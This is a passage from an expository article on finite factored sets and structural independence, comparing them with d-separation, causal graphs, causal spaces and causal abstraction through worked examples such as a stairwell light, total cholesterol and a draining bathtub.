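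But sometimes people choose special probabilities on purpose. A one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing each bit with a secret key bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This makes the encrypted text statistically independent of the message, even though it is computed from the message. Anyone who inferred structural independence from this would be wrong, however much data they had.

A more common difficulty is that finite data cannot establish exact independence. Suppose a researcher tosses the two coins 1,000 times, with the first coin fair and the second landing heads 51 per cent of the time. The researcher compares how often V is 1 after heads and after tails on the first coin. The true difference is 0.02, but chance typically shifts the observed difference by about 0.03. A significance test at the 5 per cent level would need around 20,000 tosses to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting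 the dependence.

Strong completeness does not help here, because near-independence is much more common than exact independence. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is exactly ½ with probability zero, but it lies between 0.49 and 0.51 with probability 2 per cent. Among 100 separate pairs of such coins, the chance that r falls in that range for at least one pair is about 87 per cent. A method that treats every independence it fails to reject as structural will therefore make mistakes, and more of them as it tests more variables. Independence that persists while the probabilities of the factors vary widely is better evidence of structural independence, since a coincidence at one set of probabilities would usually disappear at another.

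### The graphoid axioms

The graphoid axioms are rules for deriving new independences from known ones. Garrabrant and colleagues use them to compare structural independence with d-separation and with independence in a single distribution. In the table, X ⊥ Y means that X and Y are independent in whichever of the three senses applies, and (Y, W) is the variable whose value is the pair of values of Y and W.

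| Axiom | If | Then | Single distribution | Structural independence | d-separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y given Z | Y ⊥ X given Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y) | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | yes | yes | yes |
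| Composition | X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ W given Z | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | not always | yes | yes |
| Intersection | X ⊥ Y given (Z, W), and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y) | X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | not always | not always | yes |

The first four hold in every probability distribution, so by the soundness and completeness theorem they also hold for structural independence. Garrabrant proved them in 2021 without using probabilities, from two facts about histories. First, if X and Y have disjoint histories given C, then learning the value of Y does not change the history of X. Second, the history of a pair (X, Y) given C is the union of the history of X given C and the histories of Y given C and each value of X.

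The proof of weak union is an example. Suppose that, given Z = z, the history of X is disjoint from the history of the pair (Y, W). Then also conditioning on the value of W does not change the history of X. The history of Y given z and the value of W is contained in the history of the pair given z, so it is still disjoint from the history of X.

Composition also follows from histories, because the history of (Y, W) is the union of the histories of Y and W, and a set that overlaps with neither of them cannot overlap with their union. Probabilistic independence does not always satisfy composition. For example, if V records whether two fair coins match, V is independent of each coin but not of the pair. A distribution with exactly this pattern is not in general position, whichever factored space produced it. Tests on separate pairs of variables can therefore establish joint independence only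 if we assume that the distribution is in general position.

Intersection fails when variables determine one another. Let Y be a temperature in Celsius, W the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and X the length of a metal rod that expands with heat. Given the Fahrenheit reading, the Celsius reading is constant, so its history is empty and X is structurally independent of it. The same holds with the two scales exchanged. Intersection would then imply that the length of the rod is independent of the temperature, which is false. In probability theory, intersection holds if every combination of values has positive probability, but functional relationships make some combinations impossible.

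d-separation satisfies intersection, so no causal graph can make the stairwell's sensor reading independent of the light given the switches, and of the switches given the light, without also making it independent of all three.

Structural independence can express determinism. Garrabrant showed that X is structurally independent of itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y. The usual axioms for graphs apply only to disjoint sets of variables, so they don't cover this case. Any theory that describes a system both in detail and through summaries computed from those details must therefore give up the intersection axiom.

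## Translating causal graphs and structural causal models, and intervening

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space, provided the graph has finitely many variables and each variable takes finitely many values. The factored space implies the same independences among those variables as the graph does.

A node's parents are its direct causes. For each node, the construction adds one factor for each combination of values its parents can take. This factor holds the value the node takes if its parents have that combination. A node without parents has a single factor. To find every node's value in a given outcome, we follow the arrows from parents to children. The values of a node's parents select one of the node's factors, and the node takes the value of that factor.

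### One cause and one effect

Suppose A causes B and each is 0 or 1. A is 1 with probability 0.3, and B is 1 with probability 0.2 if A is 0 and 0.9 if A is 1. The space has three factors: A itself, the value R₀ that B takes if A is 0, and the value R₁ that B takes if A is 1. R₀ is 1 with probability 0.2 and R₁ is 1 with probability 0.9. Each factor has two values, so the space has eight outcomes.

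| A | R₀ | R₁ | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.504 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.054 |

A and B are both 1 in the sixth and eighth rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.27. This equals 0.3 × 0.9, as the graph requires.

The procedure for finding blocks gives the following histories, where "all" stands for {A, R₀, R₁}.

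| Variable | No condition | A = 0 | A = 1 | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | empty | empty | all | all |
| B | all | {R₀} | {R₁} | empty | empty |
| R₀ | {R₀} | {R₀} | {R₀} | all | all |
| R₁ | {R₁} | {R₁} | {R₁} | all | all |

Without conditioning, the history of A is a strict subset of the history of B, so A comes strictly before B. Once A is known, only one of B's two factors is relevant. If we condition on B instead, none of the three factors can be separated from the others. For example, if B is 1, four outcomes remain, but splitting off any one factor gives 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, so no split passes the test.

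The number of factors grows quickly with the number of parents. A binary node with five binary parents needs 2⁵ = 32 factors, and with ten it needs 1,024. If the five parents have no causes of their own, the whole graph has 37 factors, and an exhaustive search for blocks would have to check about 69 billion splits. Testing d-separation on the six-node graph takes almost no time. A faithful graph, when one exists, is therefore the better tool for testing independence among its own variables.

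### What the translation preserves

A distribution over the graph's variables meets the Markov condition exactly when some factorizing distribution on the translated space produces it. Each assignment of values to all the nodes selects one factor per node, and it occurs exactly when every selected factor has its node's value. The other factors can take any value. Since the factors are independent, the probability of the assignment is the product of one probability per node. Each selected factor has the distribution of its node given the values of the node's parents, so this product is the Markov product.

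The graph and the space therefore allow the same distributions over the graph's variables. By the soundness and completeness theorems, d-separation and structural independence then agree for those variables. Mayer had already proved this equivalence for his version of the translation in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*.

The translation also preserves ancestry. A node's history contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors, so one node comes strictly before another exactly when it is its ancestor.

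This last result depends on treating each node's response as a single unit. Suppose A is the result of two coin tosses and B is a copy of the first toss. The graph A → B gives A one factor with four values, which puts A before B. But if each coin has its own factor, A's history is {1, 2} and B's is {1}, so B comes strictly before A. J Bostock calls this a "huge departure" from graphs in *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (2024), because a cause need not come before its effect in structural time if part of the cause makes no difference to the effect.

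Translation does not add determinism to a graph that lacks it. The stairwell graph translates into one factor for each switch, four for the light and two for the sensor, which gives 256 outcomes, compared with eight in the direct model. In the translated space, the light has its own factors, so the switches no longer determine it, and the light and the sensor are not structurally independent given the switches. The true distribution gives each value of the light's factors a probability of 0 or 1, which counts as a coincidence in the theory. A modeller who knows the wiring can remove those four factors and make the light a function of the switches again.

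### From factors back to graphs

The reverse translation, from a factored space to a causal graph, can fail. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some factored spaces have structural independences that no causal graph over the same variables reproduces. The original stairwell model is an example.

A perfect map can also fail to exist when no observed variable is a function of the others. For example, let U₁ to U₅ be five coin tosses, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ be the sums of neighbouring pairs, so that X₁ = U₁ + U₂, X₂ = U₂ + U₃ and so on. None of the sums is a function of the other three. Neighbouring sums share a coin and remain dependent whichever of the other sums we condition on, so a perfect map would need an arrow between them. Sums that are not neighbours are independent, so they have no arrow between them. X₁ and X₃ are independent only if X₂ is a collider, which requires the arrow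 X₃ → X₂. But X₂ and X₄ are independent only if X₃ is a collider, which requires X₂ → X₃, so the arrow would have to point both ways. Adding the coins as nodes removes this contradiction, but then every sum is an exact function of its parents and faithfulness fails again.

Bostock's solution matches each pattern of shared factors with a set of graphs. Let X be the pair of coins (U₁, U₂), Y the pair (U₂, U₃) and Z the pair (U₃, U₄). X and Z are independent, and they are also independent given Y, because Y reveals the coin it shares with each of them. The set for this pattern includes both X → Y ← Z, which implies only the first independence, and X → Y → Z, which implies only the second.

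*Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2* (2024), also by Bostock, gives the general rule that every group of variables sharing a factor must have a member from which the graph's arrows lead to all the others without leaving the group. Intuitively, the shared information enters the graph at one variable and reaches the rest along the arrows. To convert a set of graphs back to factors, one keeps every pattern of sharing that all the graphs allow.

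Bostock proved that these two maps are inverses when restricted to the patterns and sets of graphs that they produce. They are not inverses everywhere. If every pair among three variables shares a factor, every allowed graph has an arrow between each pair, and none can show whether all three variables also share a factor. For three variables, the restriction leaves 15 classes out of 16 patterns. For four variables, Bostock's program counted 1,218 classes.

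The method makes the strong assumption that no information is lost, meaning that a variable's value reveals the value of every factor in its history. If X, Y and Z were sums of the coins instead of pairs, X and Z would be dependent given Y. Bostock's own counterexample is three thermometers with independent errors, where any one reading still carries information about a second after we have seen the third.

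Most translated graphs violate this assumption too. In the example with one cause and one effect, B has two values but depends on three factors with eight combinations. In a translated chain A → B → C, all three variables share A's factor, and B and C share B's factors. Bostock's rule then also allows A → C → B, which would make A and B independent given C, but in a noisy chain they generally are not. His method therefore does not undo the 2024 translation.

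### Noise terms and potential outcomes

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ), and the noise terms Nⱼ are independent of one another. If the model has no cycles, we can take each noise term as a factor and substitute the equations into one another until every variable is a function of the factors. The model is thus already a factored space with some derived variables on it. Mayer uses this correspondence in his work on inferring causal direction. In the stairwell example, the sensor's noise term is whether it errs, and the light has no noise term.

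In the translated example, the noise term of B is the pair (R₀, R₁), and B equals R₀ when A = 0 and R₁ when A = 1. Statisticians call R₀ and R₁ potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would show without and with treatment. The average effect of A on B is the difference between their means, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The 2024 construction makes R₀ and R₁ independent, which neither observation nor experiment can test. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The construction then implies that a quarter of patients recover only with the drug and a quarter only without it. The same data would result if the drug made no difference to anyone, or if it cured half the patients and prevented the recovery of the other half. Even a perfect randomised trial cannot distinguish these cases, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug.

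The assumption does not affect predictions of observations or of the effects of interventions, because a node uses only one of its factors in any outcome, so the joint distribution of R₀ and R₁ never enters the calculation. It does affect the answers to counterfactual questions about individuals. If a patient took the drug and recovered, the construction gives a 50 per cent chance that the same patient would have recovered without it, but the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In the example with A and B, the construction gives a 72 per cent chance that R₀ is 0 and R₁ is 1, and the data are compatible with a narrower range, from 70 to 80 per cent.

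Garrabrant's 2022 post "Counterfactability" uses a translation that avoids the assumption. It gives each node a single factor whose values are response functions. B has four: always 0, always 1, the same as A, and the opposite of A. Their probabilities can be anything that adds up to 1, so R₀ and R₁ can depend on each other in any way. But a binary node with five binary parents has 2³² response functions, or about 4.3 billion, and no data could determine all their probabilities. The 2024 version needs only 32 probabilities for such a node, the same ones a causal graph requires.

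### Defining an intervention

Garrabrant and colleagues do not define interventions in their 2024 paper. In a structural causal model, Pearl's operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A factored space does not contain those equations. Suppose A equals a noise term N and B copies A. If instead B equals N and A copies B, we get the same factored space, in which both variables equal N. Setting A to 1 also sets B to 1 in the first model but leaves B equal to N in the second, so we cannot determine the effect from the factored space alone.

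One reply to Chris van Merwijk's 2022 question on LessWrong was that Garrabrant's theory has no "do" operator, because "do" requires causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones. This fairly describes the stairwell model, which has no outcome where both switches are up and the light is on. We would have to enlarge the space to describe someone bypassing the switches.

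A space translated from a causal graph already contains the outcomes needed for an intervention. Mayer's thesis defines interventions for such spaces and proves that they give the same probabilities as the graph. Garrabrant's "Counterfactability" also describes a way to intervene. In terms of the 2024 factors, it sets all the target node's factors to the chosen value and leaves every other factor unchanged. The target then has that value regardless of its parents' values, as if the arrows into it had been cut.

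The intervention do(A = 1) sets the factor A to 1 in every row of the table and leaves R₀ and R₁ unchanged. For example, the second row, where A and B are both 0, becomes the sixth, where both are 1. B now always equals R₁, so it is 1 with probability 0.9, up from 0.41. Conditioning on A = 1 also gives 0.9, because A has no causes in this graph.

Intervening on B and conditioning on B give different probabilities for A. For do(B = 1), we set R₀ and R₁ to 1, and the probability that A is 1 stays at 0.3. If we only observe that B is 1, that probability rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

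These answers depend on the choice of graph. The graph B → A can produce the same joint distribution of A and B, but in its translated space do(A = 1) does not affect B, so B is 1 with probability 0.41 instead of 0.9. The joint distribution therefore cannot determine which answer is right.

### Events that support a counterfactual

Garrabrant's "Counterfactability" also defines counterfactable events without a graph. Let E be an event and W a variable that describes everything we care about. E is counterfactable relative to W if every variable that comes before E is structurally independent of W given E. Once we know that E happened, further details of how it happened give no information about W. The history of the variable that records whether E happens determines which variables come before E.

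For such an event, we can calculate what W would have been if E had happened by taking the actual outcome, replacing the factors in the history of E with their values from any outcome in which E happens, and reading off W. Garrabrant proved that the result does not depend on which outcome the values come from. Everything structurally independent of E stays the same.

The event A = 1 has the history {A}, and it fixes A completely, so it is counterfactable relative to any W. The replacement procedure is the same as do(A = 1). The event B = 1 depends on all three factors. If W includes both A and B, it is not counterfactable, since we could take the new values from an outcome where A is 0 or from one where A is 1. If W is B alone, the event is counterfactable, but we can conclude only that B would have been 1.

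In the stairwell example, "the light is on" is counterfactable relative to the sensor reading, because once the light is on, the sensor's probabilities do not depend on which switch is up. We can put the switches in either of the two positions that turn the light on, keep the sensor's error as it was, and get the same reading. The event is not counterfactable relative to the switches. So we can sometimes ask what would follow from changing a derived variable without adding impossible worlds. The same question arises for a temperature that many arrangements of particles can produce.

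Garrabrant compares events that are not counterfactable to images with too low a resolution. To ask what would have happened if B had been 1, we must first choose a more detailed event within B = 1 that is counterfactable. He also requires it to come no later than the original event, so that we don't simply specify the whole world. Intervening and conditioning are two ways of adding this detail. Choosing R₀ = R₁ = 1 gives the causal answer, in which A keeps its probability of 0.3. If we instead choose at random among the four outcomes where B is 1, according to their probabilities given B = 1, A has a probability of 0.66, the same as when we condition on B = 1.

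Garrabrant wanted to clarify a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the results one would expect after learning that the agent had taken them, while causal decision theory ranks them by the results they would cause. He shows that the two agree when every available action is counterfactable relative to the agent's utility and the causal version is defined, at least for an agent that makes no observations before choosing. He thinks neither theory gives the right way to add detail in other cases, and that the right way depends on how the agent reaches its decision.

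A reader objected that the history of any real event includes almost everything that happened on Earth before it, so a counterfactable event would have to describe nearly the whole state of the world. Someone replied by suggesting conditioning on what is already known and working in a coarser model, both of which make histories smaller. This is reasonable, but the answer then depends on what the modeller chooses to leave out.

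### Causal spaces

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) takes interventions as basic instead of deriving them. It defines a causal space as a probability distribution P on a product of components, usually one for each variable of interest, together with a causal kernel K_S for every set S of components. For an outcome ω and an event F, K_S(ω, F) is the probability of F after someone sets the components in S to their values in ω.

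The kernels must satisfy two axioms. Setting no components leaves P unchanged, and setting the components in S gives them exactly the chosen values. For an intervention that draws the values of the components in U at random from a distribution Q, the new probability of F is the average of the kernel:

P_do(F) = ∫ K_U(ω, F) Q(dω).

For the graph A → B, the components are A and B. Under the kernel for A, B equals 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the value of A, while the kernel for B leaves the probability that A equals 1 at 0.3. Kernels can also describe continuous variables. In one of the paper's examples, places have an average altitude of 1,000 metres and an average temperature of 10 °C. Fixing the altitude at 1,020 metres lowers the average temperature to 9 °C, but heating or cooling a place does not change its altitude.

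Both theories use product spaces, but the factors of a factored space are independent under every distribution it allows, while the components of a causal space can depend on each other. For instance, ice cream sales and shark attacks rise and fall together although neither affects the other. A factored space must represent this dependence with a shared factor, such as the weather. Park and colleagues' causal spaces can represent it with only the two components, a probability measure P that makes them dependent, and kernels under which setting one leaves the other's distribution unchanged.

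The kernels can also describe variables that influence each other. In another example, if a government fixes the supply of rice, the price changes, and if it fixes the price, farmers produce a different amount. A structural causal model with such a cycle may have no solution or several, but the kernels simply list the result of each intervention.

This also works in continuous time. For example, setting a randomly moving particle's position to zero at time 1 doesn't affect its earlier path, whereas learning that it was at zero at time 1 changes the probabilities of its earlier positions.

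This freedom makes causal spaces less useful for inferring causes from observations. The axioms hardly connect the kernels to P, so the same P is compatible with A affecting B, B affecting A, or neither affecting the other. The structure of a factored space does constrain P, so observed independences can be evidence about that structure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks better capture the assumptions needed to identify causal effects from observational data, and don't want to replace those frameworks.

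They also restrict interventions to whole components. In their example of a die, making a six certain forces the probability of every other result to zero, so one cannot separate the intervention from its effect. A quantity computed from several components, such as their sum, has no kernel. "Counterfactability" covers some of these cases, since its definition applies to any event. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) takes another approach, defining maps from one causal space to another, where the second can describe the same system more coarsely. It also defines products of causal spaces, whose parts are causally independent.

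Later work applies such products to data from several environments. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) constructs kernels for the products, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) combines one causal space per environment so that the environments are independent, much like factors.

*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) considers effects on single events instead of whole variables. If setting the components in U never changes the probability of an event, the event is independent of those components after any intervention on U. In the example with A and B, setting B never changes the probability that A is 1. So A and B would be independent if an experimenter assigned B at random, although they are dependent in the original data.

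Any space translated from a causal graph yields a causal space, because setting a node's factors gives the kernels. The kernels record the distributions of R₀ and R₁ separately but not how the two depend on each other. A causal space therefore does not need to assume that they are independent, but its kernels are not enough to answer counterfactual questions about individual patients. Park and colleagues mostly left counterfactuals to future work. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) puts the factual and counterfactual worlds into one causal space. The modeller can make the two worlds causally independent, and they then remain independent after any intervention that sets them independently. The modeller can also make an event in one world causally equal to an event in the other, and the two then almost surely coincide after the corresponding intervention. In the drug example, the modeller would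 have to state how recovery with the drug depends on recovery without it, whereas the 2024 construction assumes that the two are independent.

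## Modelling several levels of abstraction in one space

A gas can be described by the kinetic energy of each particle or summarised by its temperature. Garrabrant and colleagues want one model to contain both the detailed description and the summary. In their example, X is a list of detailed quantities, such as the particles' energies, and Y is the mean of those quantities. Z is Y plus independent noise, and could represent a thermometer reading.

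Once we know the mean, the individual energies add no information about the reading, so X and Z are independent given Y. Once we know the individual energies, the mean is a constant, so Y and Z are independent given X. But the reading depends on X and Y together. As with the stairwell light, d-separation cannot reproduce this combination because it satisfies the intersection axiom, so no causal graph over X, Y and Z is a perfect map. The natural graph X → Y → Z implies the first independence but not the second.

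### Marking deterministic variables in a graph

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to deterministic variables in 1990. In their version, called D-separation, the modeller marks the nodes that are exact functions of their parents. A set C of nodes determines a node if the node belongs to C, or if the node is marked and C determines all its parents. Mooij (2026) proves in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that D-separation given C is the same as ordinary d-separation given the set of all nodes that C determines. He credits the observation to the AI coding tool Claude Code.

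D-separation covers the example of the mean and the noise, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that it does not. If the graph X → Y → Z marks Y as a function of X, then conditioning on X fixes Y. Y then cannot vary with anything, so it blocks every path that starts from it, and Y is D-separated from Z given X. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013; first presented in 1988) describes an earlier rule that gives the same answer, because it blocks a path whenever the conditioning set C determines any node on it.

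D-separation misses some independences because it uses the fact that Y is a function of its parents but not which function it is. Suppose Y is the sum of two coins, and W is a noisy copy of the second coin. Given the first coin and Y, we can find the second coin by subtraction, so it is constant and therefore independent of W. D-separation misses this independence because its rule for finding determined nodes goes only from parents to children, and the second coin has no parents.

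*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) relies on a completeness theorem that explains the omission. If D-separation does not separate two variables, some choice of functions and probabilities makes them dependent. For example, if Y recorded only whether both coins landed heads, then tails on the first coin would leave the second unknown. D-separation is therefore complete for graphs that leave the functions open, but a modeller may also know that Y is a sum, which the graph does not express.

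Cancellation causes a similar error. Suppose a program finds the weight of a box's contents by subtracting the weight of the empty box from the total. In a graph of this calculation, the box's weight affects the result both directly and through the total, so the box's weight and the result are not d-separated. But the box's weight cancels out, so in a factored space whose factors are the weights of the box and the contents, the history of the result contains only the weight of the contents.

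### Two coins, their sum and a noisy reading

We can build the example as a factored space with the three coins from earlier. Let X be the pair (U₁, U₂) and Y the sum U₁ + U₂. (The mean is half the sum, so it has the same histories.) The third coin is the noise, and Z = Y + U₃. The table gives the histories without conditioning, then given each value of Y, then given each value of X.

| Condition | Possible outcomes | X | Y | Z |
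|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all eight | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Y = 0 | 000, 001 | empty | empty | {3} |
| Y = 1 | 010, 011, 100, 101 | {1, 2} | empty | {3} |
| Y = 2 | 110, 111 | empty | empty | {3} |
| X = (0, 0) | 000, 001 | empty | empty | {3} |
| X = (0, 1) | 010, 011 | empty | empty | {3} |
| X = (1, 0) | 100, 101 | empty | empty | {3} |
| X = (1, 1) | 110, 111 | empty | empty | {3} |

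The histories of X and Z are disjoint for every value of Y, so X and Z are structurally independent given Y. Likewise, Y and Z are structurally independent given X. Without conditioning, the history of Z shares the first two coins with the histories of both X and Y, so Z is structurally dependent on each of them. The factored space therefore has the combination of independences and dependences that no graph can reproduce.

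X and Y have the same history even though Y contains less information, so they are simultaneous in structural time. Both come strictly before Z. Likewise, if each particle's energy is a factor, the temperature of a gas is simultaneous with the complete list of energies, and the mean energy of half the particles comes strictly before the mean energy of all of them. Structural time therefore does not separate levels of description. Y is more abstract than X because Y is a function of X, but X is not a function of Y.

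### One causal model for each level

The main rival approach, causal abstraction, keeps a separate causal model for each level and specifies how to translate between them. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when such a translation is exact. They use two maps. The first, τ, converts each detailed state into a high-level state, for instance by averaging. The second, ω, converts each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the high-level model. The translation is exact if, for every permitted intervention i,

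τ(P_low under do(i)) = P_high under do(ω(i)).

We can intervene on the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention and carry it out in the high-level model. Both methods must give the same distribution.

The definition puts two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one intervention on the detailed model, so that it can be carried out. The map ω must also preserve order. If one intervention extends another by setting additional variables, its translation must either extend the other's translation in the same way or be identical to it.

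Without the second condition, the high-level model could describe an untouched system as one that someone had altered. Suppose X₁ is random and X₂ always equals −X₁, so their sum is always 0. If we set X₂ to 0, the sum varies. A high-level model could match all the distributions while treating the varying sum as the untouched system and the constant sum as the result of an intervention that sets it to 0.

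Averages satisfy the definition only in special cases. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that when several causes affect several outcomes linearly, the translation to averages is exact if every cause has the same total effect. For example, suppose one unit of the first cause adds 3 to the first outcome and 1 to the second, while one unit of the second cause adds 2 to each. Both causes have a total effect of 4, so the average outcome rises by 4 for each unit increase in the average cause, whichever cause changes.

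In general, with n causes, m outcomes and a total effect of a, the coefficient is an/m. The theorem as printed gives a/m, which omits the number of causes. The result also requires every permitted intervention on the causes to set all of them at once. If someone set only the first cause, the average would still vary with the second, so the intervention would not correspond to setting the average to any value.

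An exact translation may not make anything simpler, so Beckers and Halpern added stricter definitions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In the last of these, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and its value is computed from that group alone. Beckers and Halpern consider this definition the cleanest, but they expect the weaker ones to suit some applications better.

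### Setting total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a summary without an exact translation. In its simplest form, it is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, researchers once assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, and some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found the opposite.

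The choice of variable explains the conflict. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 70, for a total of 190. One diet raises LDL to 140 and another raises HDL to 90. Both bring the total to 210, but they change the risk of heart disease in opposite directions. Setting the total to 210 therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the problem in general form. If two low-level interventions have different effects but translate to the same high-level intervention, the high-level model cannot match both effects. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that total cholesterol and heart disease may have no valid causal graph. A graph without an arrow fails because the two are correlated, and under a natural reading of the interventions, a graph with an arrow in either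 direction fails too.

A factored space contains both the total and its parts, but it does not determine how to set the total either. As a simplification, suppose LDL and HDL are separate factors, each either low (0) or high (1). LDL is high in half the population and HDL in a fifth, and the risk of heart disease is 30 per cent when only LDL is high and 5 per cent when only HDL is high. Among people with a total of 1, four in five have high LDL, so their average risk is 25 per cent. This average depends on how common each way of reaching that total is in the population. If we start with someone whose levels are both low, we can bring the total to 1 by raising LDL, which gives a risk of 30 per cent, or by raising HDL, which gives a risk of 5 per cent.

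The factored space can at least show that the intervention is ambiguous. By Garrabrant's 2022 definition, the event "the total is 1" is not counterfactable relative to heart disease, because the disease still depends on which level is high. Totals of 0 and 2 are counterfactable, because only one combination of levels produces each. If the disease depended only on the total and some separate noise, every total would be counterfactable.

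This closely matches the requirement in causal abstraction. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post about Rubenstein and colleagues' paper, explains that a variable is a good choice if its effect is the same however one brings about its value. One reader replied that the problem also arises outside Pearl's framework, because any claim about what would happen if X were true has to cover many possible worlds in which X is true, and there is no principled way to weight them.

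One remedy, used in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021), is to require the modeller to state which low-level intervention implements each high-level one, or to give a probability distribution over low-level interventions if necessary. If a researcher changes total cholesterol only through a few similar diets, replacing LDL and HDL with the total then introduces only a small error, but the error is larger if any diet is allowed.

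Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, put total cholesterol and its parts, LDL and HDL, into one causal model. Their model has the usual equations and a list of permitted states, which here are those where the total equals the sum of its parts. Setting LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180 has no solution, because the parts sum to 190. Setting only the total to 210 also has no solution, because the equations still hold LDL at 120 and HDL at 70.

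To carry out the intervention, we must also disconnect at least one part from its equation. If we disconnect LDL, it rises to 140, and if we disconnect HDL, it rises to 90. If we disconnect both, any two levels that add up to 210 are possible. Similarly, we can move a point on a plane to a new x-coordinate by sliding it sideways, sliding it along the line joining it to the origin, or rotating it around the origin, depending on which of its other coordinates we disconnect.

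Causal constraints models, which Blom, Bongers and Mooij introduced in 2020, address constraints from a different source, namely systems that have settled into equilibrium. Mooij's 2026 paper develops a more tractable class of models for such systems. In his main example, water flows into a bathtub at a constant rate and out through a drain. At equilibrium, outflow equals inflow, outflow is the drain's area times the square root of the pressure, and pressure is gravity times depth.

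Suppose that, in suitable units, the inflow is 2, and gravity and the drain's area are both 1. The pressure and the depth are then both 4. Mooij describes three ways to fix the depth at another value. Fixing it at 1 gives the following results.

| Way of setting the depth to 1 | Outflow through the drain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the side of the tub at that height, so that it overflows | 1 | 1 |
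| Disable the drain and redirect the inflow to the outflow | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at that height and keep it full | 2 | 4 |

Each method of setting the depth replaces a different equation, so Mooij's notation for an intervention specifies the equation as well as the variable and its new value. Unlike total cholesterol, the depth is not a sum of parts, so an intervention can be ambiguous even when the variable is not a summary.

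If we restrict the inflow, the drain's area and gravity to finitely many values and take them as independent factors, outflow depends only on inflow, pressure depends on inflow and the drain's area, and depth depends on all three. Outflow then comes before pressure in structural time, and pressure before depth, which is also the causal order Mooij derives from the equations. Cutting the tub reverses that order. We can't predict this reversal from the factored space, because it contains no outcome in which inflow and outflow differ.

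### Independence, approximation and learning

Factored spaces are most useful for analysing independence between variables at different levels. The particles, their mean and every other function of them have histories in the same space, so the same independence test applies to all of them. In causal abstraction, the low-level and high-level models have separate graphs, and neither graph includes the map τ between them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers keep the levels apart because no graph could contain both and still be a perfect map.

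The separation can be avoided, though. Beckers and colleagues show how to merge a detailed and a high-level model by combining their variables and equations and allowing only states that agree with τ. Garrabrant and colleagues object that constraint-based models cover only a fixed list of variables and have no counterpart of d-separation. The second objection has weakened since 2024, because Mooij now offers a separation rule for systems of equations that accounts for determinism. His rule still has the gap described above, since it counts an external input as determined only if we condition on that input itself.

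Causal abstraction handles approximate summaries much better. A real thermometer responds to the particles that strike it rather than to the mean of the whole gas, so even when the mean is known, the individual energies carry a little information about the reading. To model this with the coins, let Z be 1.01 × U₁ + 0.99 × U₂ + U₃. When the sum of the first two coins is 1, Z now depends slightly on which of them landed heads. Given Y, the history of Z grows from {3} to {1, 2, 3}, so X and Z are no longer structurally independent.

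The theory cannot represent that the difference is small. If two averages each cover a million independent, equally variable quantities and share just one of them, their correlation is one in a million. But their histories overlap, so they are structurally dependent, just as two identical averages are.

Beckers and Halpern left approximate abstraction to future work in 2018, but later papers measure how far a high-level model departs from the detailed one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, allows any map that reaches every high-level state, defines the error of the resulting abstraction, and calls the abstraction consistent if its error is zero. A modeller can then trade some accuracy for a simpler model. A factored space model would need a similar measure before it could describe most real summaries.

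Neither approach has a general method for finding the right summary from data. Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among the exact translations of a model, and their definition requires a detailed causal model to start with. Some newer work, including *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), tries to find the summaries automatically. That paper also widens the range of interventions to include those that depend on a variable's original mechanism, such as doubling the value it would otherwise have had.

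Factored spaces could in principle use purely observational data, including independences among summaries that nobody listed in advance. But searching through all possible summaries takes a lot of computation, and the independences would not show how to intervene on the summaries found. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* similarly warns that even a graph uniquely identified by data may wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

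### Neural networks

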